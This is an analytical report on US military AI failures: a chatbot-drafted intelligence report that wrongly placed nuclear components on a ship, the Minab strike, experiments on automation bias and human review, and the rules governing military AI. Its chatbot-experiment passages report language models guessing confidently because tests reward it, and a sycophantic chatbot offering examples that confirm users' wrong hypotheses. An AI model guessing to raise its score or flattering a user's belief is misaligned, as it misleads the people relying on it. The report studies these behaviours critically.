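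The choice of tool may matter less for accuracy. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

It is also unclear which headquarters released the report. The senators' letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, attributes it to Special Operations Command Pacific. CNN attributes only the intelligence about the manifest to that command, and describes the report's author more loosely as a special operations command analyst. An investigator would need to settle this early, because the review failed at the headquarters that released the report.

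The ship's real cargo is unknown, and so is how far the boarding teams were from the ship when the order to stop came. "Preparing to board" could describe men in a helicopter or men checking equipment on a deck hours away. The aircraft could have been carrying the teams or only watching the ship. Some headlines go further than the evidence. TechRadar described the report as placing "nuclear arms on board", while CNN's sources spoke of components. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) uses the most alarming source's judgment as its headline.

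No named official has publicly confirmed the account, and the Pentagon has not denied it. Wilkinson reports that the two House Democrats who wrote to Trump in October said the episode "could have easily precipitated a war with China". They added no evidence that it happened.

The core of the story is still fairly credible. Four people described the same sequence of events to reporters who published their names, and nothing in it is technically surprising.

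### How a language model gets a cargo wrong

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. Training first teaches it to produce text like its training data, and later to give answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. A false sentence can be highly probable because similar sentences usually appear in that kind of answer.

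Training can also teach a model to guess, as Kalai and three colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper written largely at OpenAI. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. The paper proposes penalizing errors. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent sure, since at exactly 90 percent the expected gain and loss are both 0.9 points.

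OpenAI published results with the paper from a test of short factual questions, which the models had to answer without looking anything up. Its older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered about as many correctly, 22 percent, but only 26 percent incorrectly, because it declined to answer about half of the questions instead of guessing.

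Both models were out of date by the time of the ship incident, and The Maritime Executive notes that recent frontier models make things up less often. But nobody outside the government knows which model the analyst used, so no published error rate can be applied to the ship report. A score on trivia questions would also be weak evidence of how accurately a model reads a manifest alongside intercepted messages.

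Giving a model documents to work from reduces guessing, but combining fragments from several documents introduces another kind of error. Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps, an intercepted call mentions the company receiving them, and a news article links a company with a similar name to a nuclear program. All three may be accurate. A chatbot asked what the ship is carrying can combine them into a fluent sentence about nuclear components, although no document identifies the pumps that way and the two companies may be unrelated. Vacuum pumps have many ordinary industrial uses, so even an expert could not tell from the manifest whether these were meant for a nuclear program.

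This example is hypothetical, but it shows why the remedy depends on whether the chatbot made up a cargo or misread an entry about one. A reviewer can quickly expose a made-up cargo because no line in the sources supports it. If the chatbot overread an ambiguous entry, the reviewer would have found a real line in the source, and would have needed more knowledge and time to notice that it supported a weaker claim.

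If each factual claim in a report has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a report with 20 claims has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error. If the chance per claim is 0.1 percent, the chance of an error in the report is still about 2 percent. TechRadar reports that GenAI.mil users entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. If only one answer in 10,000 were seriously wrong, ten million prompts would yield a thousand such answers. The department would need a way to find the few that concerned ships, since most would concern paperwork.

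### Why the second use of AI mattered

A careful reader knows to doubt an answer that visibly comes from a chatbot. After the analyst had AI rewrite the finding as a standard report, it no longer looked like a chatbot's answer. It looked like the sort of document that military officials trust, according to Știrile ProTV's translation of CNN's story.

Officials had reasons for that trust. When a person writes a report by hand, much of the work goes into showing where the information came from, and an analyst who has no source for the source line will usually notice. A properly formatted report was therefore decent evidence that somebody had done the work. AI can fill in every required field with plausible text in seconds, so the format now shows very little about what the analyst checked.

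Rewriting can also change the content. For example, a summary that drops the word "possibly" presents a lead as a fact. No account establishes that this happened here, but an inspector could check by comparing the chatbot's first answer with the finished report, if both survive.

The officials who reviewed the report had to investigate before they learned that AI had helped to write it, which suggests that it wasn't labeled as AI-assisted. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* describes the second step as unintentionally laundering the data. "Laundering" is an apt word, although the article adds details that CNN's text doesn't support.

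The analyst apparently used AI to format a claim that nobody had checked. Using AI for formatting saves analysts tedious work and is harmless if someone has already checked the claims. According to TechRadar, it is unclear whether the analyst knew of the misinterpretation before the report circulated. Nothing in the public accounts suggests deceit, and the analyst more likely trusted the chatbot, given the research summarized by Defense One (2026) on how readily people accept a chatbot's answers.

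### The rules that should have stopped it

US intelligence agencies already had rules against unsupported claims. Congress demanded better standards in 2004, after intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks and in assessing Iraq's supposed weapons. One of the Iraq errors closely resembles the ship case. In 2002 most agencies judged that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes for nuclear centrifuges, while experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for something else. After the invasion, investigators concluded that they were for ordinary rockets.

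Two directives from 2015 contain the main rules. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, lists nine tradecraft standards, and Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations. Under these rules, the analyst and any reviewer had several chances to stop the ship report.

| Step | Requirement | What it should have exposed |
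|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | Distinguish source information from assumptions and judgments (203) | Whether a document named nuclear components or the chatbot inferred them |
| The analyst accepts the answer | Consider alternatives and explain uncertainty (203) | Ordinary explanations for the same goods |
| AI drafts the report | Describe the quality of sources and methods (203) | The chatbot's part in reaching the conclusion |
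| The analyst prepares to send it | Cite sources so that readers can find them (206) | A central claim that its cited source does not support |

The citation requirement was the best chance to catch the error. To meet it honestly, the analyst had to cite the source for the claim about the cargo, and anyone who opened that source would have found a weaker claim or none at all. But the requirement works only if someone opens the source, because a chatbot can cite a real document for a false claim that the document doesn't support.

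Directive 203's rule on uncertainty could also have helped. It gives probability terms fixed ranges, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 95 to 99 percent for "almost certain." If the report had called the presence of nuclear components "unlikely" or given it "roughly even odds," the military might still have watched the ship, but commanders would have had less reason to send armed teams.

It is less certain that the directives applied. They bind the agencies of the intelligence community, but a special operations command is a military headquarters, so an inspector would have to find out which rules the Pentagon had extended to its analysts. The directives also govern analytic products, in which an analyst draws conclusions, rather than raw reports, which pass on what a source said. CNN's sources described a standard intelligence report, which could mean either. If the analyst sent out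 the chatbot's conclusion as a raw report, the citation rules may not have covered it, and commanders would have had even more reason to think a real source had identified the cargo.

Neither directive was written with chatbots in mind, and officials told CNN that no other guidance has since covered them. Different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different orders and safety standards, and no single set of rules governs how they verify the output, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Cohen, one of the two CNN reporters, said on air that there was "consternation" inside the Pentagon over the lack of overarching guidance and "no consistency across the branches", The Daily Beast reports.

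The Pentagon could defend some of this variety. According to The Indian Express, analysts and officials told CNN that the decentralized approach creates room for both innovation and error. A tool that translates intercepts also needs different tests from one that summarizes manifests. But a common minimum standard would leave plenty of room for experiments. It could require a source check before release and a disclosure in the report of what AI contributed. The source check would mostly restate existing tradecraft standards. If the analyst ignored standards that already applied, a supervisor who enforces them would do more good than a new rule.

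### Caught in time or caught late

A defender of the military can say that the system worked, since a person found the error, nobody boarded the ship, and only some fuel and effort were wasted. It also makes sense to prepare a team while the intelligence is still being verified, as long as verification has to finish before anyone boards. A ship moves, and a commander who waits for perfect intelligence before readying a team may lose the chance to act.

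The main detail missing from the public accounts is whether the review that caught the error had to finish before the boarding could begin. If such a review was required before every boarding, the last safeguard worked as intended, but if it happened only because an official had doubts, the next false report could go unchecked. CNN's text doesn't explain why officials looked deeper when they did. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the mistake, a detail missing from the CNN passages that Slashdot quotes. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show whether the analysts received the report as part of a set procedure.

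The error was caught late, which counts against the reassuring view in any case. The analyst, anyone who approved the report and the officers who planned the operation had all let the claim through. When officials did check it, they had to question a formal report in the middle of a war, with forces already moving.

The danger this created is harder to judge. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none of the chemicals. The false accusation caused a lasting grievance but no fighting. An armed boarding without China's consent would have been considerably more dangerous, though war was far from certain.

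The *Yinhe* case also shows that a search of the ship would eventually have exposed the 2026 error, whatever the diplomatic damage. That made the error easier to recover from than a false report that leads to a missile strike, which cannot be undone.

According to Știrile ProTV, the CNN source who said the ship case was not isolated was talking about hallucinations in general. The source did not claim that other false reports had nearly set off operations, and gave no number. Several veteran officials, including some who broadly favor military AI, added that the technology pressures analysts to produce and distribute intelligence faster, and that younger analysts are more inclined to trust it. These are impressions, but the officials who favor the technology have little reason to exaggerate its faults.

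If they are right, the ship case is weak evidence of how often the checks succeed. It became known because someone caught the error and several people later talked about it. A false report that nobody questioned would still be in the files, and analysts or chatbots may since have used it as a source.

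## Whether human review catches AI errors

The Pentagon promises that people make the final decision, and the senators want people to check AI output before anyone acts on it. Both rely on human reviewers to notice the AI's errors. In experiments, reviewers' success varies greatly. It seems to depend on whether they form a view before seeing the AI's answer, and on what other evidence they can consult.

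### Approving and checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also describes the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

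A rule that a human must approve every strike doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the target. An officer can sign a target file because it looks complete and plausible, without comparing it with a recent satellite photograph, and the signature won't show whether the officer made that comparison. This matters most for stale data, which only newer evidence can expose.

Even a careful reviewer cannot catch some errors. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives the software's recommendation too much weight. But software can also leave out options or warnings, so the commander never gets to consider them.

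### Experiments with chatbots

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The two Wharton School researchers ran three experiments in which 1,372 people answered seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

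Most participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, each time with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8 percent of the answers right. The 238 people who had access to it got 71.0 percent right when the chatbot was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80 percent of the time.

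This sabotaged chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it got about 51 percent right overall, somewhat more than people without it. A more accurate tool would presumably help more. But access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72 percent) as without it (75 percent).

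In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. With this money and feedback, they rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other participants, but still accepted more than half.

In the Wharton researchers' third experiment, participants were about as confident in their answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, which suggests that they mostly hadn't noticed its errors. Defense One reported that the researchers found people relying on AI even when they knew it was wrong, but the experiments don't show that.

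A chatbot can also mislead people without telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people look for the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". If a chatbot then offers 8-10-12, its example follows the real rule but also fits the wrong guess.

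The standard chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had no instructions to flatter users. Only 5.9 percent of the participants who used it found the rule, and average confidence rose by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. When the chatbot presented random even numbers regardless of the person's guess, 29.5 percent found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points.

Batista and Griffiths of Princeton also show mathematically that a perfectly rational user would be misled in the same way. If the chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world, each example makes the user more confident. But the share of users who favor the right hypothesis does not change on average.

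The researchers caution that the task is abstract and the stakes are low. Still, their findings suggest how intelligence analysis could go wrong. An analyst who suspects that a ship is carrying nuclear components could ask a chatbot for supporting evidence, receive only accurate facts and become more certain of a false conclusion. Asking the same chatbot again would not provide an independent check on that conclusion.

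### Experiments with military personnel

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After answering, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

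On the easier images, where a person could see the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of all AI-advised trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets were more willing to change their answer if they had heard that the adviser was extensively tested, which is sensible if the claim is true. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference.

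The researchers also classify about 45 percent of trials in both groups as algorithm aversion, meaning that people rejected correct advice. This figure is much weaker evidence because it appears to include every trial in which people received correct advice and kept their first answer, even if that answer was already right.

The 2022 data come from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. They found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to overtrust it, and those who knew more judged it better. The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample, which may explain part of their advantage, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of this knowledge from that of military training.

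The results of an Israeli study point away from automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with a replica of a real AI targeting system. The 2,015 participants were Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, summarizes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information eliminated the difference.

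This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine. But as Shereshevsky describes it, the study measured willingness to approve strikes, and a reluctant reviewer can still approve a strike on the wrong building. Added detail could even be dangerous when the data is stale, because three details from the same outdated record are more persuasive than one but no more accurate.

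*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Australia in which 81 trainee officers watched video clips of a person drawing either a weapon or a harmless object and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers then blurred the clips for a second group, with the same result.

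That second group had only 27 people, too few to rule out a sizable effect. The scenes were also simple, and the trainees could see the person for themselves. Someone reviewing a list of coordinates or a report on a ship's cargo usually can't see what it describes.

### From the laboratory to the command center

In the Wharton study, people followed a chatbot's wrong answers about 80 percent of the time, while West Point cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer about 8 percent of the time. Training accounts for only part of this gap, since even the public sample in the aircraft test switched 18 percent of the time. The tasks also differed. The cadets had to commit to an answer before receiving advice, and they had the evidence in front of them. The Wharton participants could ask the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle, and those who asked may have been the ones who were stuck.

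This suggests that a simple precaution would be to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with this idea from another experiment, in which researchers planted hallucinations and outdated information in a chatbot's answers. The people who relied on the chatbot least tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently once they had verified its response.

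Experience probably helps too. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong AI advice misled medical students the most and had no net misleading effect on doctors with 11 or more years of practice. But expertise does not fully protect against AI errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians who used an advanced chatbot showed significant automation bias.

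Real operations are also harder than the laboratory in other ways. The Wharton chatbot was wrong half the time, which gives an alert person many chances to become suspicious. A good military system is rarely wrong, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones. Wartime staff are also tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms.

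None of these experiments tested working intelligence analysts on real reports. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior US officers and found that their trust in AI depended on its precision, human control and outside oversight. Their stated attitudes don't show how many errors they would catch at the end of a long shift.

### What a second reviewer adds

The value of a second reviewer depends on where that person looks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 10 are wrong because they rest on outdated records. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the wrong targets leaves 2. A second reviewer who works independently and also catches 80 percent leaves an average of 0.4, with about a one-in-three chance that at least one wrong target gets through.

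If the second reviewer consults the same outdated database and the same sources as the first, the errors that the first missed look just as convincing to the second. The second review may then add no protection, leaving 2 wrong targets. If both reviewers check only the outdated database, they may catch none of the errors, leaving all 10.

Careful reviewers can also reject sound targets. If the first reviewer mistakenly rejects 5 percent of the 990 sound targets, there would be about 50 false rejections alongside 8 correct ones. A commander in a hurry might start to overrule the reviewer because most of the objections were wrong, even though the 8 correct ones had prevented strikes on bad targets.

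### A thousand targets in a day

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis, that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That is about one every 86 seconds, but like the Pentagon's 96-hour figure, the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

If 100 reviewers worked around the clock, each would handle 10 targets and could spend 2 hours and 24 minutes on each one. They could also have done much of the review before the war, because the attackers chose when to start it. But if a target had been on a list for years, reviewers may have checked it carefully when it was added and not reviewed it since.

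According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected fighters in Gaza, had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect, and point instead to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

There are still good reasons to worry that reviewers have too little time. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at Carnegie, told O'Connor that the window for reviewing intelligence and confirming that a target is legitimate is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow, though he gave no measured review times. He also warned that a design flaw can cause outsized problems when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

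Staffing figures lend his concern some support. The Army corps that is the main example of Maven's success did its targeting with one-hundredth of the staff needed in 2003. Each target could still get as much human judgment as before if the software removed only clerical work, but it gets less if the software also removed people who used to ask questions.

Pressure on reviewers may also grow as a war continues. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks a force has worked through its prepared list of targets and commanders demand new ones. The Minab school was struck on the first day, when planners had presumably had the most time to prepare. Lack of time for review is therefore a less obvious explanation for that strike than for errors later in the war.

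### Errors made without AI

People also make grave targeting errors on their own. On August 29, 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Military personnel had watched his car for about eight hours but still mistook his ordinary errands for preparations for a bombing. An Air Force investigation later blamed confirmation bias and communication failures.

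In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Accepting that output would have saved the passengers. Aegis was automated, though it was not AI in today's sense.

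In 2021 Azmat Khan and colleagues at The New York Times examined more than 1,300 Pentagon documents on civilian casualties and visited dozens of strike sites. According to Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?*, they found that the military routinely failed to distinguish civilians from combatants and rarely faced consequences.

Software could prevent some of these errors if someone acts on its warnings. A program can compare thousands of target records with new satellite images every week, which no staff could do by hand, and flag every site where a wall, a playground or a separate entrance has appeared since the last review.

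The history of human error weakens any argument that the military should go back to older methods. It doesn't establish that AI-assisted targeting is safer, because that would require error rates for comparable strikes with and without the software, and the Pentagon has published none. Even if the software lowers the error rate, total errors could still rise if the number of strikes grows faster than the rate falls. Shereshevsky warns that a force able to generate 50 lawful targets a day will cause far more destruction than one that finds 100 a year, even without breaking the law.

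### Checking the result afterwards

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing military tasks can produce the same errors faster. A military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

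The worked example supports his point. Its 80 percent catch rate is invented, and the only way to find the real rate is to examine past strikes and reports and count the errors that reviewers caught and missed. The third Wharton experiment also offers some support, because people who were paid for correct answers and told immediately when they were wrong rejected twice as many bad answers. Feedback on a strike comes much later, if at all.

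Assessment afterwards can't replace review beforehand, because it comes too late for the people in the building that was hit, but it can stop the same flaw from destroying another. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units record both system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that would help prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects the people who use it. The former senior official, who had worked on deploying AI in combat, suggested that the urgency of getting the models into use might be why.

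## What safeguards existed and how far they were followed

When the war with Iran began, the US military already had written rules against errors much like those at Minab and in the ship case. Some were binding and some were closer to advice, and the department had lost many of the people whose job was to apply them. The senators' general charge that the department's leaders treated governance as an obstacle is well supported, but it is much harder to show that a particular missing safeguard led to either error.

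### What NSM-25 required

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on October 24, 2024. Its aims included developing AI safely and using AI to strengthen national security, according to the summary in *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The detailed rules were in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*.

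The framework prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised a constitutional right such as free speech, or to take humans out of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Two other prohibitions had exceptions, and both are relevant to the reported errors:

- An agency could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to detect whether civilians were present, unless it had rigorously tested the system and trained people took responsibility for the estimate.
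- An agency could not send out an intelligence report based solely on AI output unless a warning let readers recognize this.

The framework also set conditions for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously harm national security, safety or people's rights. An agency had to assess the risks and the quality of the data, test the system under realistic conditions, and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It also had to train operators, guard against automation bias and monitor the system once it was in use. The agency's chief AI officer could waive these minimum practices in writing. The agency also had to list its high-impact uses every year.

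The warning requirement fits the ship case closely. The report apparently had no label disclosing the use of AI, so if the requirement applied, somebody probably broke it. The department could argue that the report was not based "solely" on AI, and so was exempt, because the chatbot had read real intercepts and an analyst had decided to send its conclusion. CNN's sources described analysts working without common rules for chatbots, which suggests few of them had heard of the requirement.

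It is less clear how the framework applied to Minab. No public account describes the Maven Smart System, which Central Command personnel used, estimating civilian casualties there. Its list of recommended targets could still have counted as high-impact if commanders used it as a principal basis for choosing what to strike. Central Command would then have had to assess the quality of Maven's data, but such an assessment covered a system's data in general and could easily have missed one outdated record.

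### The revocation and what replaced it

Trump revoked NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, about 14 weeks after the Minab strike, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance. The ship report dates from the spring, so it probably came before the revocation too. The senators have reason to object to the loss of these rules, but that loss cannot explain the Minab strike and probably doesn't explain the ship incident.

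The rules may have lost authority earlier, because in January 2025 Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). An officer who expected the framework to disappear would have had little reason to build procedures around it, but nobody has reported that officers at either command held back for this reason.

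The White House gave its reasons in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), which called NSM-25 outdated and criticized "ideological mandates" and dangerous dependence on single vendors. In the memorandum, Trump also blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. The complaint about slowness is plausible, because testing and written assessments take time, but the White House named no tool that the rules had delayed. It also didn't explain which mandates were ideological, or how rules about risk had made the military depend on one supplier.

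The new memorandum keeps some of the old aims. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", agencies must test them, and commanders remain accountable for respecting civil liberties. But Trump left most of the detail to later documents:

- By September 3, the Pentagon had to update its directive on autonomy in weapons.
- By the same date, the White House budget office and an interagency committee had to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems.
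- By October 3, defense and intelligence officials had to produce standard testing methods, a training curriculum and a strategy for managing AI risk.

It is unclear whether the agencies met these deadlines. Even if they did, Trump had canceled the old rules 90 days before the new policy was due. This gap supports the senators' charge better than the cancellation alone, because an administration that only wanted different rules could have kept the old ones until the new ones were ready.

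The new policy may resemble the old one. Trump told its drafters to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the budget office's 2025 rules for civilian agencies, which also require testing, risk assessment and human oversight for high-impact AI. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and analyzing unintentional failures, but its public text doesn't require anyone to do it. That omission is more worrying for cases like these two, though a classified annex may contain the requirement.

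Outside readers disagree about the memorandum. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses its assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service". Klare sees a more cautious approach than the administration took in 2025. Both can be right, because the memorandum could be stricter than Trump's first policy and still weaker than NSM-25.

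The only concrete penalty in the public text applies to suppliers, not to commands that use untested tools. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, unless an agency head grants a waiver of up to a year. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* connects this penalty to the Anthropic dispute.

### Rules for weapons and for other tools

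The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI, Directive 3000.09, probably did not apply to either incident, because neither involved an autonomous weapon. The directive, last revised in January 2023, is binding within the department. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The directive also requires realistic testing, including for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

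Targeting software is close to the limit of what the directive covers. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out and ranking potential targets, which is roughly what Maven does. But the definition treats these as functions of a weapon system, and Maven is separate software that gives information to people. The House proposal to extend the directive to mission planning also implies that its drafters thought the directive did not cover planning tools.

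Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The revision that Trump ordered could bring planning software under the directive or loosen the rules for weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare.

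The Pentagon's six Responsible AI tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, cover more systems but have less force. They concern governance, users' trust in a system, management of a product throughout its life, validation of requirements, cooperation with industry and allies, and the workforce. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the tenets by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, told NPR that they are only a memo, "not a department instruction" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

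The tenet on users' trust, which calls for training and monitoring, could have mattered at Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* cites officials who said some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir says it is not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Training on what the software did not check might have corrected the personnel's misunderstanding. Their misunderstanding is the most direct link reported between weak AI governance and the strike, but the officials who described it are unnamed, and it is not known why the personnel expected Maven to flag old information.

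Testing requirements are strictest for weapons. Federal law requires realistic operational tests before a major weapons program goes into full production, but that requirement doesn't cover chatbot subscriptions. The authorization to operate checks security, not accuracy, so a chatbot can enter service before anyone has measured how often it misreads a cargo manifest. The office that oversees the mandatory operational tests has also lost most of its staff.

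| Safeguard | Binding? | Targeting software | Chatbot used for intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 framework | Yes, until June 5, 2026 | Yes, if high-impact or used to estimate casualties | Yes, with a warning on reports based solely on AI |
| Responsible AI tenets | Only weakly, as a memo | Yes | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Operational testing law | Yes | Only if part of a major program | No |
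| Civilian harm policy (Instruction 3000.17) | Yes | Yes, because it covers the strike itself | Only if an operation endangers civilians |

The department has shown that it can write firm rules for generative AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on September 8, ten days before CNN published the ship story. Programmers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, review it about as rigorously as code written by hand, and record which models they used. They may not enter nonpublic information into AI tools that the department hasn't approved.

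A similar rule for intelligence would have required the analyst to check the claim about the ship's cargo and record the chatbot's role in it. The instruction weakens the senators' broadest charge, because the department issued it while pursuing the AI Acceleration Strategy. But it makes the lack of a common rule for intelligence reports harder to excuse, since an error in such a report can lead the military to send armed teams toward a ship.

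### What the GAO found

Czyz's team at GAO published its review, *Artificial Intelligence*, on October 14, 2026. A 2024 Senate committee report led to the review, so neither incident prompted it. GAO's premise is that responsible development helps troops adopt AI "quickly and confidently", so its criticism is awkward for leaders who think safeguards cause delay.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about ten AI projects, with purposes such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Most had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets, but the answers that KJZZ reports were uneven:

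- Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.
- Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

The last answer is partly good news, since a team has to look for risks to find them. The uncertainty about monitoring is more troubling, because a system can pass its tests and later give wrong results as its data become outdated. But some of the projects were at an early stage. The department had also reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so ten selected projects can illustrate problems without showing how common they are.

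GAO also checked progress on the Department of Defense's 2022 plan for putting responsible AI into practice. Military Times reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization that placed the Pentagon's AI office under the department's research chief.

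The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the Pentagon discuss common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, four parts of the Pentagon had difficulties that joint discussion could have eased, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

The council stopped meeting before Trump took office, so Hegseth did not start the lapse. It continued for about seven months of Trump's administration and ended while Hegseth was in charge. Officials said the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI, which suggests a shortage of staff more than hostility to rules.

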